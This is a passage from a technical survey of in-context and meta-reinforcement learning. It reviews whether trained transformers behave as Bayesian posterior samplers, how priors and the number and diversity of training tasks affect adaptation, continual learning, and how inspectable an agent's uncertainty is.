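For tasks with several states, the theorem requires a change to the training. The ordinary DPT draws each action separately, so in the corridor with a reward at one unknown end it would wander back and forth, as posterior sampling does if it samples a new environment at every step. The modified version also takes as input the states and actions since the start of the episode, and treats those actions as if they were optimal. Once it has gone left, that action fits only environments with the reward on the left, so it keeps going left. The experiments used the ordinary version, which Lee and colleagues describe as a convenient approximation.

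With the modified training, posterior sampling's guarantees carry over. If no test task is more than $C$ times as probable as it was in training, the average regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is at most about

$$C\,H^{3/2} S \sqrt{AK}.$$

A task that never occurs in training makes $C$ infinite, so the bound offers no protection in a new kind of environment.

### Two conditions for a posterior sampler

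Chen, Du and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether trained transformers match the theorem in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* A network counts as a posterior sampler if some prior and some fixed rule for acting in each possible environment would reproduce its action probabilities. This definition is generous, because a network that had learned a slightly wrong prior could still qualify. Chen and colleagues derived two conditions that every posterior sampler must meet.

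A network that infers the task as a Bayesian would must give the same action probabilities after any two histories with the same sufficient statistic. In a bandit with Gaussian rewards and known noise, that statistic is the number of times the agent has tried each action and the total reward from it. Rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 from an action should therefore have the same effect as 0.8 and 0.2, or as 0.5 twice. Chen and colleagues tested this by either sorting all the steps in a history from the lowest reward to the highest or replacing each action's rewards with random numbers that had the same average.

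The other condition is that action probabilities must form a martingale, meaning that their expected future value equals their present value. Suppose an agent gives the door a 20% chance of being the best choice. What it observes next could raise or lower that probability, but the average over possible observations, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is, must still be 20%. If the agent expected new evidence to raise the probability on average, it should have raised it already.

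DPT predicts only actions, so it can't simulate future rewards. Chen and colleagues therefore trained two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ predicts the best action and the reward from it, while GDPT predicts the next action and reward in recorded runs of Thompson sampling.

The tests covered bandits with Gaussian rewards, bandits with rewards of 0 or 1 (Bernoulli), and linear bandits, where the average reward is a weighted sum of two features. Each test of the sufficient statistic compared the action probabilities for 5,000 histories with those for their altered versions, and checked whether the average difference was zero. Each test of the martingale condition generated 5,000 imagined continuations of one history.

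All three transformers failed every test of the sufficient statistic. The largest of DPT's 56 p-values was 0.0002, and many were below $10^{-100}$. DPT′ failed every martingale test. GDPT failed all but two of 80, both in Bernoulli bandits, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094.

But the networks often made good decisions. In the Gaussian bandits, GDPT's regret closely followed Thompson sampling's, although its action probabilities differed. Chen and colleagues conclude that good performance isn't evidence of posterior sampling. This seems right, since almost any sensible rule will pick a good action once an agent has tried five actions a hundred times each.

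### How much do the rejections prove?

The results show that these networks are not exact posterior samplers for their training tasks. They provide much less information about how large the deviation is or how much it reduces reward, because a test with 5,000 samples can detect a tiny effect. Suppose that altering a history changes the probability of an action by a varying amount, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An average shift of 0.2 points would then be enough for a p-value below 0.01, and a shift of less than 2 points would give $10^{-150}$.

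Many of the altered histories are also unlike anything in the training data. In a Bernoulli bandit, sorting puts all the failures before all the successes. A true posterior sampler would ignore the order, but a network trained on a finite amount of ordinary data wasn't trained on such sequences. The replacement rewards are also unusual, with a standard deviation of about 0.58, compared with 0.3 for the noise in the training tasks. A Bayesian agent that didn't know the noise level should respond to that difference, so failing this test doesn't rule out Bayesian inference with a broader model of the noise.

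The martingale results for DPT′ have a more basic problem, which is that even a perfectly trained version would fail. In the maze with the door, it would choose the door in 20% of imagined continuations. Its training taught it to predict the reward from the best action, so it would then always imagine 3 points and become certain that the door is good. In the other 80% it would take the known route, learn nothing and stay at 20%. The average is

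$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36,$$

not 0.2. A proper Bayesian agent that chose the door would imagine 3 points only a fifth of the time, and its average would stay at 0.2.

In a follow-up experiment, Chen and colleagues changed the architecture of DPT and DPT′ so that the order of the history couldn't affect the output. Sorting then made no difference, but the networks still failed all the replacement and martingale tests. Chen and colleagues infer that sensitivity to order wasn't the main cause of the violations. But the remaining tests were the ones with unusually noisy rewards and the ones that DPT′ can't pass, so order may have mattered more than they suggest.

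GDPT's martingale failures are the strongest evidence against Bayesian inference in these networks. Its rewards come from the actions it predicts, so a perfect version would pass the test, and it generates the continuations itself, so nobody has altered them. Rejection is still more likely than it should be, because errors can build up over a continuation of up to 450 steps and because the network predicts rewards with a Gaussian, which only approximates the Bayesian prediction in the Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits. But GDPT also failed in the linear bandits, where the Bayesian prediction for a given action is Gaussian, so the approximation probably doesn't fully explain the failures.

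These results are compatible with those of Mikulik and colleagues, who measured the average size of the deviations on typical 20-step histories and found them negligible. Chen and colleagues tested whether the deviations were exactly zero, using small four-layer transformers and histories of up to 500 steps. The memories in the 2020 experiment may also have kept some information about order, which could affect the choice of action in a longer task.

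Small deviations from Bayesian inference are tolerable if the user only wants high reward on familiar tasks. They matter more to someone who relies on the theory, because posterior sampling's protection against misleading data comes from applying Bayes' rule exactly, and a network whose beliefs drift in a predictable direction doesn't have that protection.

Chen and colleagues didn't test any MDP with more than one state. In theory, the ordinary DPT doesn't match posterior sampling in such MDPs, because it doesn't keep one sampled environment for a whole episode. It is not known how much this matters, or whether a network with the modified training would come closer to posterior sampling.

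### Writing the prior down

A designer can also choose the prior explicitly and leave the inference to a network. Zighem and Vie (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers studying in-context reinforcement learning have neglected the choice of prior, because they take their training tasks from whatever mazes or robot simulators are available. Zighem and Vie instead generate artificial MDPs, which takes little computation.

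Each MDP has 2 to 32 states and 2 to 4 actions. The states lie along a chain, on a grid, in a mesh or in no order, and most actions lead to nearby states. For each MDP, the program also draws a number $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 5, then draws all the MDP's transition probabilities from Dirichlet distributions with that $\alpha$. The results of actions are almost deterministic when $\alpha$ is low and become more random as it rises. Most rewards are zero, and the rest can be positive or negative.

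This is a hierarchical prior within a single task, because all the actions in an MDP share an unknown $\alpha$. If each of the first few actions always has the same result, an ideal learner will conclude that the others probably do too, including those it hasn't tried.

For every state and action, the network receives the number of visits, the average reward and the observed frequency of each next state, rather than the step-by-step history. In an MDP these statistics contain everything relevant, and their size doesn't grow as the agent learns. For a 5-by-5 grid with four moves they come to 2,700 numbers, while 500 episodes of 50 steps would give a transformer 25,000 steps to read. The network's output can't depend on the order of events, or on individual rewards beyond their average, so it automatically meets Chen and colleagues' first condition. Nothing guarantees that it meets the second,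 and nobody has tested whether it does.

Zighem and Vie use a graph network, which treats states as points and possible transitions as links between them. It makes 20 passes over the graph, each updating every state and action with information from the states that may follow. Without the learned adjustments, this step would be an average weighted by the observed frequencies, like the sum in the equation for $Q^*$, so the network can learn something close to planning. It is trained to predict a slightly softened version of each MDP's best policy, so its ideal output is the average of these policies over the posterior.

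The table shows the median, over 12 runs, of the number of episodes needed to reach a good policy. UCB-VI is an optimistic method that learns a model, and Q-learning estimates action values without one. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a 4-by-4 grid with holes and sometimes slips.

| Environment | Graph network | UCB-VI | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 grid | 6 | 16 | 469 |
| 5-by-5 grid | 6 | 53 | 1,205 |
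| FrozenLake | 27 | 46 | 1,014 |

The network's advantage over UCB-VI grew from less than threefold on the small grid to almost ninefold on the larger one. One would expect this from a good prior, since a learner without one has to try every action in every state. The test grids also weren't just draws from the prior. Every ordinary move in them loses a point, while on average two thirds of the rewards in the artificial MDPs are zero.

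On FrozenLake, the comparison depends on the threshold for a good policy. Zighem and Vie required 95% of the possible improvement over random behaviour for eight episodes in a row. The network's policy levelled off slightly below the optimum, so it would never have met a threshold near 100%. Zighem and Vie also tested the network with 24 passes instead of 20, after seeing that 24 worked slightly better on the same environments.

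The experiment mainly shows the value of a prior, because neither competitor had one. Measuring how good the network's inference is would require comparing it with posterior sampling or BAMCP under the same prior, as Duan and colleagues did for RL² with posterior sampling. Zighem and Vie also point out that their training target is right for an agent that receives a fixed dataset, and that the best way to explore may be quite different. Like posterior sampling, the target does not depend on how many episodes remain.

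With a fixed dataset from random wandering, the network did about as well as a cautious planning method whose main setting Zighem and Vie had tuned on FrozenLake. Random wandering seldom reaches the goal there, so the network has to rely heavily on its prior. Zighem and Vie leave open when such a prior helps and when it misleads. The network's designers set the prior, and it doesn't change from one environment to the next. After a hundred deterministic grids, the network would start the next one as unsure about slipping as it was in the first, whereas Wilson and colleagues' agent would have learned that slipping is unlikely.

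## Which approach suits few tasks, a stream of tasks or unfamiliar tasks?

The methods described so far fall roughly into three groups: explicit hierarchical models, such as the 2007 method; latent-variable meta-learners, such as VariBAD, which summarise the current task in a few numbers; and in-context agents, such as RL², which respond directly to their own history. Some methods fall in between, such as GLiBRL, which has an exact posterior like the first group and learned features like the second.

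No published experiment seems to compare all three under the same conditions, so the table combines results from separate studies of very different problems. A dash marks a combination that none of these studies tested.

| Condition | Explicit hierarchical model | Latent-variable meta-learner | In-context agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 training tasks or fewer | Worked after 16 mazes, with features chosen by hand | Mixed: 2 to 8 tasks were enough in some simple problems, 10 were too few in another | Poor in prediction problems; — in reinforcement learning |
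| Thousands of training tasks | Worked, but only in small problems | The usual setting, with good results | The usual setting, with good results |
| Tasks arriving one at a time | Suits the method; some gains on old tasks too | — | Learning stalled when tasks were very diverse |
| New task inside the training range | Fast if the model's assumptions hold | Nearly optimal in a small grid | Nearly optimal in small problems, no adaptation to new game levels |
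| New task outside the training range | Can open a new class, but then starts almost from scratch | Failed on new games, did well on new robot-arm tasks | Possible in prediction problems if training was wide enough |
| Computation in training | Small for simple models, up to days for flexible ones | Heavy, but only once | Heavy, but only once |
| Computation in a new task | Often heavy | Light, unless the agent plans | Light |
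| Uncertainty open to inspection | Yes | Partly | Not directly |

### How many training tasks are enough?

Researchers usually train meta-learners in a simulator that can generate new tasks on demand. Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, studied what happens when training tasks are limited. Suppose the goal can lie anywhere on a half-circle, and an agent trains on ten goals. The best policy for those ten tasks checks only those ten points. This policy is Bayes-optimal for a prior that wrongly rules out every other goal.

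The remedy is to smooth the list of tasks before training on it. If a single number $\theta_i$ describes each of $n$ training tasks, the smoothed prior is

$$\hat f(\theta) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \mathcal N(\theta;\, \theta_i, h^2).$$

The kernel density estimate $\hat f$ places a bump of width $h$ on every task and averages the bumps. The agent trains on tasks drawn from $\hat f$. The bumps have the same purpose as the widening in *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL*, and they should get narrower as tasks accumulate.

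If the cost of a step is at most $C$ and a task lasts $T$ steps, the policy that is optimal for $\hat f$ loses at most

$$2\,C\,T \int |f(\theta) - \hat f(\theta)|\, d\theta$$

compared with the Bayes-optimal policy for the true prior $f$. The proof is short. Exchanging one prior for the other changes the expected cost of any policy by at most half this amount, and the argument makes the exchange twice, once for each policy. With ten steps, costs of at most 1 and a total variation of 0.01 (which makes the integral 0.02), the bound is 0.4 points. The earlier bound for posterior sampling with a wrong prior was 2 points in the same case. It grows with the square of the length of the task, while this one grows only in proportion to the length, because the policy is the best one for the learned prior.

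Making the integral small is harder. For a reasonably smooth density over $d$ numbers, the bound on the error falls as $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of tasks. Halving the bound takes 8 times as many tasks if tasks differ in one number, and 1,024 times as many if they differ in eight colour costs. For an unrestricted transition model of a maze, the number of tasks needed is far too large to be practical. Rimon and colleagues show that $d$ can be replaced by a smaller number if the tasks vary mainly in a few directions, which the agent can find from the data.

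A hierarchical model with a fixed formula largely avoids this problem. If the eight costs come from Gaussians, the errors in the estimated means and variances fall as $1/\sqrt n$ however many costs there are, so four times as many tasks halve the errors. This is the main argument for explicit models when tasks are scarce. But if the formula is wrong, more tasks only bring the agent closer to the best prior that the formula allows, which is still wrong.

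When there is a finite list of possible tasks, the agent can count how often each occurs. Rimon and colleagues' bound for this case grows with the square root of the number of possible tasks and doesn't depend on how rare the rarest one is. Brunskill and Li's agent doesn't benefit from transfer until it has met the rarest kind of task, because Brunskill and Li want good performance in every task. Rimon and colleagues consider average performance, which a rare task hardly affects even if the agent has never met it.

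These theorems assume that the agent knows the exact parameters of every training task and can compute a Bayes-optimal policy. Rimon and colleagues' practical method, VariBAD Dream, needs neither. It uses VariBAD's summary at the end of an episode to describe each task, smooths the distribution of these summaries and draws new ones from it. VariBAD's decoder then simulates the rewards and transitions of these new "dream" tasks, and the policy trains on them along with the original tasks.

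They tested this on the half-circle with 15 runs and 50 new goals. With 10 training goals, VariBAD failed with or without dreams. With 20 or 30, the dreams helped modestly, and with 40, ordinary VariBAD was already close to optimal, so smoothing helped only in a narrow range. The experiment also shows that a network may need many training tasks to discover a simple fact, in this case that the goals lie on a half-circle. A designer who knew this could have written down a suitable prior without any training tasks.

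The smoothing method also matters. Rimon and colleagues tried making new tasks from weighted averages of old summaries, which worked less well. They suggest that the shape of the task distribution may be responsible, because the goals lie on a half-circle and averaging them gives points inside it, where there are never any goals.

### Many similar tasks or a wide range?

The number of training tasks is only part of the problem, because a thousand similar tasks may prepare an agent badly for an unusual one. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, analyse this for networks that predict sequences. They separate two sources of error. One is that a network trained on a limited number of tasks may not have learned the right predictor. The other is that even an ideal Bayesian predictor needs time to identify the task. After $T$ observations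 of task $\theta^*$, their bound on the second error contains a term proportional to

$$\frac1T \ln\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)},$$

where $\pi$ is the density of the training tasks. This is the fixed handicap from Fu and colleagues' analysis in another form.

For example, suppose each task is a single number, and one agent learns its prior from a Gaussian distribution of tasks while another learns from a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1. For a task at 10, the negative log of the prior density is 51 under the Gaussian and 9.7 under the Student t, so the agent with the Gaussian prior needs about five times as many observations to make up for the low density. For a task at 1, the Gaussian is slightly better (1.4 against 1.8).

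Heavy tails require more training tasks, though, because the network rarely sees the extreme ones. Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on linear regression problems of up to 64 examples. With unlimited training tasks, heavier tails made predictions worse for typical tasks and better for tasks far from the centre of the training distribution. That improvement disappeared when there were few training tasks.

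In another experiment, they varied how strongly each observation depended on earlier ones. When the number of training tasks fell from 5,000 to 500, the error on unshifted tasks tripled if the dependence was strong but hardly changed if it was weak. In reinforcement learning, each state also depends on the last, so in-context agents may need thousands of training tasks too. This is an extrapolation, because the networks in the experiment didn't choose actions.

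An explicit model can get heavy tails more cheaply, as full inference did from only four mazes in the red-square example.

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varies both the number of training tasks and their spread. Each of its 480 transformers was trained on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, spread over angles from 15° to 180°. Those trained on few tasks memorised them and did badly on others. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow range predicted well only within that range. When many tasks were spread over at least about 120°, the transformers also did well on tasks at 175°. Adding layers didn't lower this threshold.

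*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves for a simplified model that diverse training can lead to good predictions for tasks that had zero probability in training, and finds the same in transformers. An exact Bayesian predictor with the training distribution as its prior could never identify such a task, because no amount of data raises a probability of zero, so a network that succeeds on one is not doing exact Bayesian inference with that prior. Deviations from Bayesian inference can therefore be useful outside the training range. Chen and colleagues detected deviations in trained transformers, but nobody has shown that they are of this kind.

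### When the new task needs new skills

All these tasks differ in only a few numbers. In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) looked at tasks that differ much more, such as separate Atari games. They compared three meta-learners with the simple alternative of training one policy on all the training tasks and then fine-tuning it, which means continuing ordinary training on the new task.

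Their easiest test used Coinrun, a game in which the agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The agents trained on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and then had 2 million steps to learn each of 20 new levels. Fine-tuning learned fastest and reached the highest scores in all three cases. Reptile, a simplified relative of MAML, improved less, and RL² didn't improve at all. More training levels gave fine-tuning a better start.

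In the second test, a robot arm trained on ten tasks, with five demonstrations of each, and then had to learn an eleventh without demonstrations. Fine-tuning did about as well as Reptile across the five tasks tested, and much better than PEARL or learning from scratch. On Atari, the agents trained on up to ten games and then had 100,000 steps in each of five new ones. Learning from scratch was competitive on these games. For example, pretraining on ten games with Reptile helped in Assault but hurt in Ms Pacman and Beam Rider.

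PEARL started the new robot tasks at about the same level as the other pretrained agents and then failed to improve. Mandi and colleagues suspect that its encoder never learned to produce a useful summary, because the training tasks looked so different that the policy could recognise each one from a single image. The same reasoning applies to any method based on inferring the task. An agent that sees Pong on the screen has no hidden task to identify, but it still has to learn to play, and a posterior over other games doesn't provide that skill. Even an explicit hierarchical model that recognised the game as new would help little.

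The comparison favours methods that change their weights, since RL² and PEARL had to keep theirs fixed for up to 2 million steps. Mandi and colleagues mention later work in which extra gradient steps helped such methods. The three meta-learners in their comparison also date from 2016 to 2019. GLiBRL's more recent results on new robot-arm tasks suggest that inferring the task can still help when new tasks share enough with the old ones. None of these experiments included an explicit model with hand-chosen parameters, which would be hard to write down for camera images.

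### When tasks keep coming

Hierarchical models suit a stream of tasks because the posterior after one task becomes the prior for the next. With exact inference, the final beliefs don't depend on the order in which the data arrived. Approximate inference only partly preserves this property, but Fu and colleagues' agent still improved slightly on old tasks while it learned new ones. *Lifelong Incremental Reinforcement Learning with Online Bayesian Inference* presents a method that works without a signal that the environment has changed.

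An agent that keeps a separate model for every task needs more storage as the number of tasks grows. Pan and colleagues treat learning many tasks with limited resources as a separate goal, alongside retaining old skills and acquiring new ones. A mixture needs less storage because it keeps one model per cluster of tasks.

The most direct evidence on networks that keep training comes from Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*. They built a grid world called Banyan, where an agent makes a goal object by combining and transforming other objects in the right order. The agent sees the map and the goal but not the recipe. The maps, the objects and the structure of the recipes change, but the rules for combining objects stay the same.

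The agents trained on one set of tasks and then on another. The more varied the first set, the less their success rate dropped when the tasks changed. New recipe structures also improved their later performance on the first set, but new maps and objects had no visible effect on that performance. In a second environment, with continuous movement, using 1,000 recipes instead of one reduced the drop from about 0.95 to 0.5, which is still large.

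Seth and colleagues then gave the agents ten sets in a row. Each set combined $n$ maps with $n$ recipe structures, so $n = 16$ gives 256 combinations and $n = 256$ gives 65,536. With $n = 16$, success at the end of a set rose from 0.69 in the first to 0.94 in the tenth. With $n = 256$, success barely dropped between sets but stalled, rising only from 0.79 in the third set to 0.81 in the tenth. Over the same period, success on the first set rose from 0.77 to 0.93 without further practice, so the agent ended up better at the first set than at the tenth, which it had just trained on.

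In hierarchical terms, the network kept learning what all tasks share but almost stopped learning what was specific to each new set. Seth and colleagues suspect that early experience biases what the network can learn later. Larger networks, a transformer, replaying old tasks and a method for keeping networks trainable all failed to restore steady improvement. Giving each set its own output layer didn't help either, and success fell to about 0.1 each time the set changed. Kinetix, a physics-based environment, showed the same pattern, although most of the ten-set results rest on only three runs.

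Advice to train on as many tasks as possible therefore calls for caution. Task diversity helps an agent whose weights will stay fixed, as the prediction experiments also show, but it can hinder one that has to keep learning. Judging by Fu and colleagues' design, a model with separate parameters for each task might avoid the stall, but nobody seems to have tried one on Banyan. The latent-variable cell is empty because PEARL, VariBAD and GLiBRL revisit all their training tasks throughout training.

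### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

No published test appears to compare the 2007 method, or a similar explicit model, with a recent meta-learner. *Single Episode Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zha and colleagues, 2019) comes closest. It compares Killian and colleagues' hidden-parameter model with MAML and with the paper's own latent-variable method, SEPT. In SEPT, one policy controls the first two to eight steps of an episode, using actions intended to reveal the environment's dynamics. An encoder summarizes these steps, and a second policy uses the summary for the rest of the episode. Every method had a single episode in each new environment.

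In the navigation task, where the same action can have opposite effects in the two versions, Killian and colleagues' agent took 34 steps on average, MAML 49 and SEPT 20, with each failure counted as 50. An agent that knew the hidden parameters took 12. MAML adapts to rewards, and it received almost none before the goal. On the acrobot, Killian and colleagues' agent took 169 steps, more than the 114 taken by a single policy with no adaptation, while MAML took 99 and SEPT 100. In the HIV task, Killian and colleagues' agent couldn't adapt within the episode.

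Explicitly inferring the hidden parameters therefore helped when a blend of old policies was useless, but not when one policy worked tolerably everywhere. However, the single episode put Killian and colleagues' agent at a disadvantage, because they designed it to explore for an episode before training a policy, and here it had to train during the episode. The agents also had only two to eight distinct training environments, and the hidden-parameter model adapts using a single estimate rather than a full posterior. The result is therefore weak evidence about hierarchical Bayesian methods in general.

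The differences in computation are clearer. One navigation episode took the hidden-parameter agent about 2,600 seconds, roughly 50,000 times as long as the 0.05 seconds MAML took. On the acrobot, training took the hidden-parameter agent 25 hours, compared with about 20 minutes for MAML and 40 for SEPT. The hidden-parameter agent spends most of its time in a new task training a policy on simulated experience, which using a prior doesn't require. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* avoids this step by training the policy in advance and updating only the posterior in a new task. The time for that update still grows at least with the square of the number of features, which is one reason to learn a few good features instead of listing many by hand.

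### Can anyone see what the agent believes?

Yang and colleagues have medical treatment in mind, where a person may want to know how uncertain the agent's estimates are before it acts. An explicit model gives that person the probability that the patient belongs to a new class, or the mean and variance of a parameter with a known meaning. The accuracy of these numbers depends on the model and the inference used to compute them.

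Latent-variable meta-learners also give a spread with their summaries, but the numbers have no fixed meaning and may be poorly calibrated. GLiBRL's policy does not use its posterior variances, but a monitor could, for example by handing control to a person when the variances are large. None of these studies tested whether such a monitor would detect an unfamiliar task in time.

An in-context agent's belief about its task has to be inferred from its actions and internal activity. Its action probabilities are an unreliable guide, because an agent that is sure of the task may still choose at random between two equally good actions, and one that is unsure may act decisively if the same action is best in every task it considers possible. Mikulik and colleagues read Bayesian counts from a network's memory, but they could check the result only because they had chosen problems with a known answer,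 and no such answer is available for a new patient or an unfamiliar robot.
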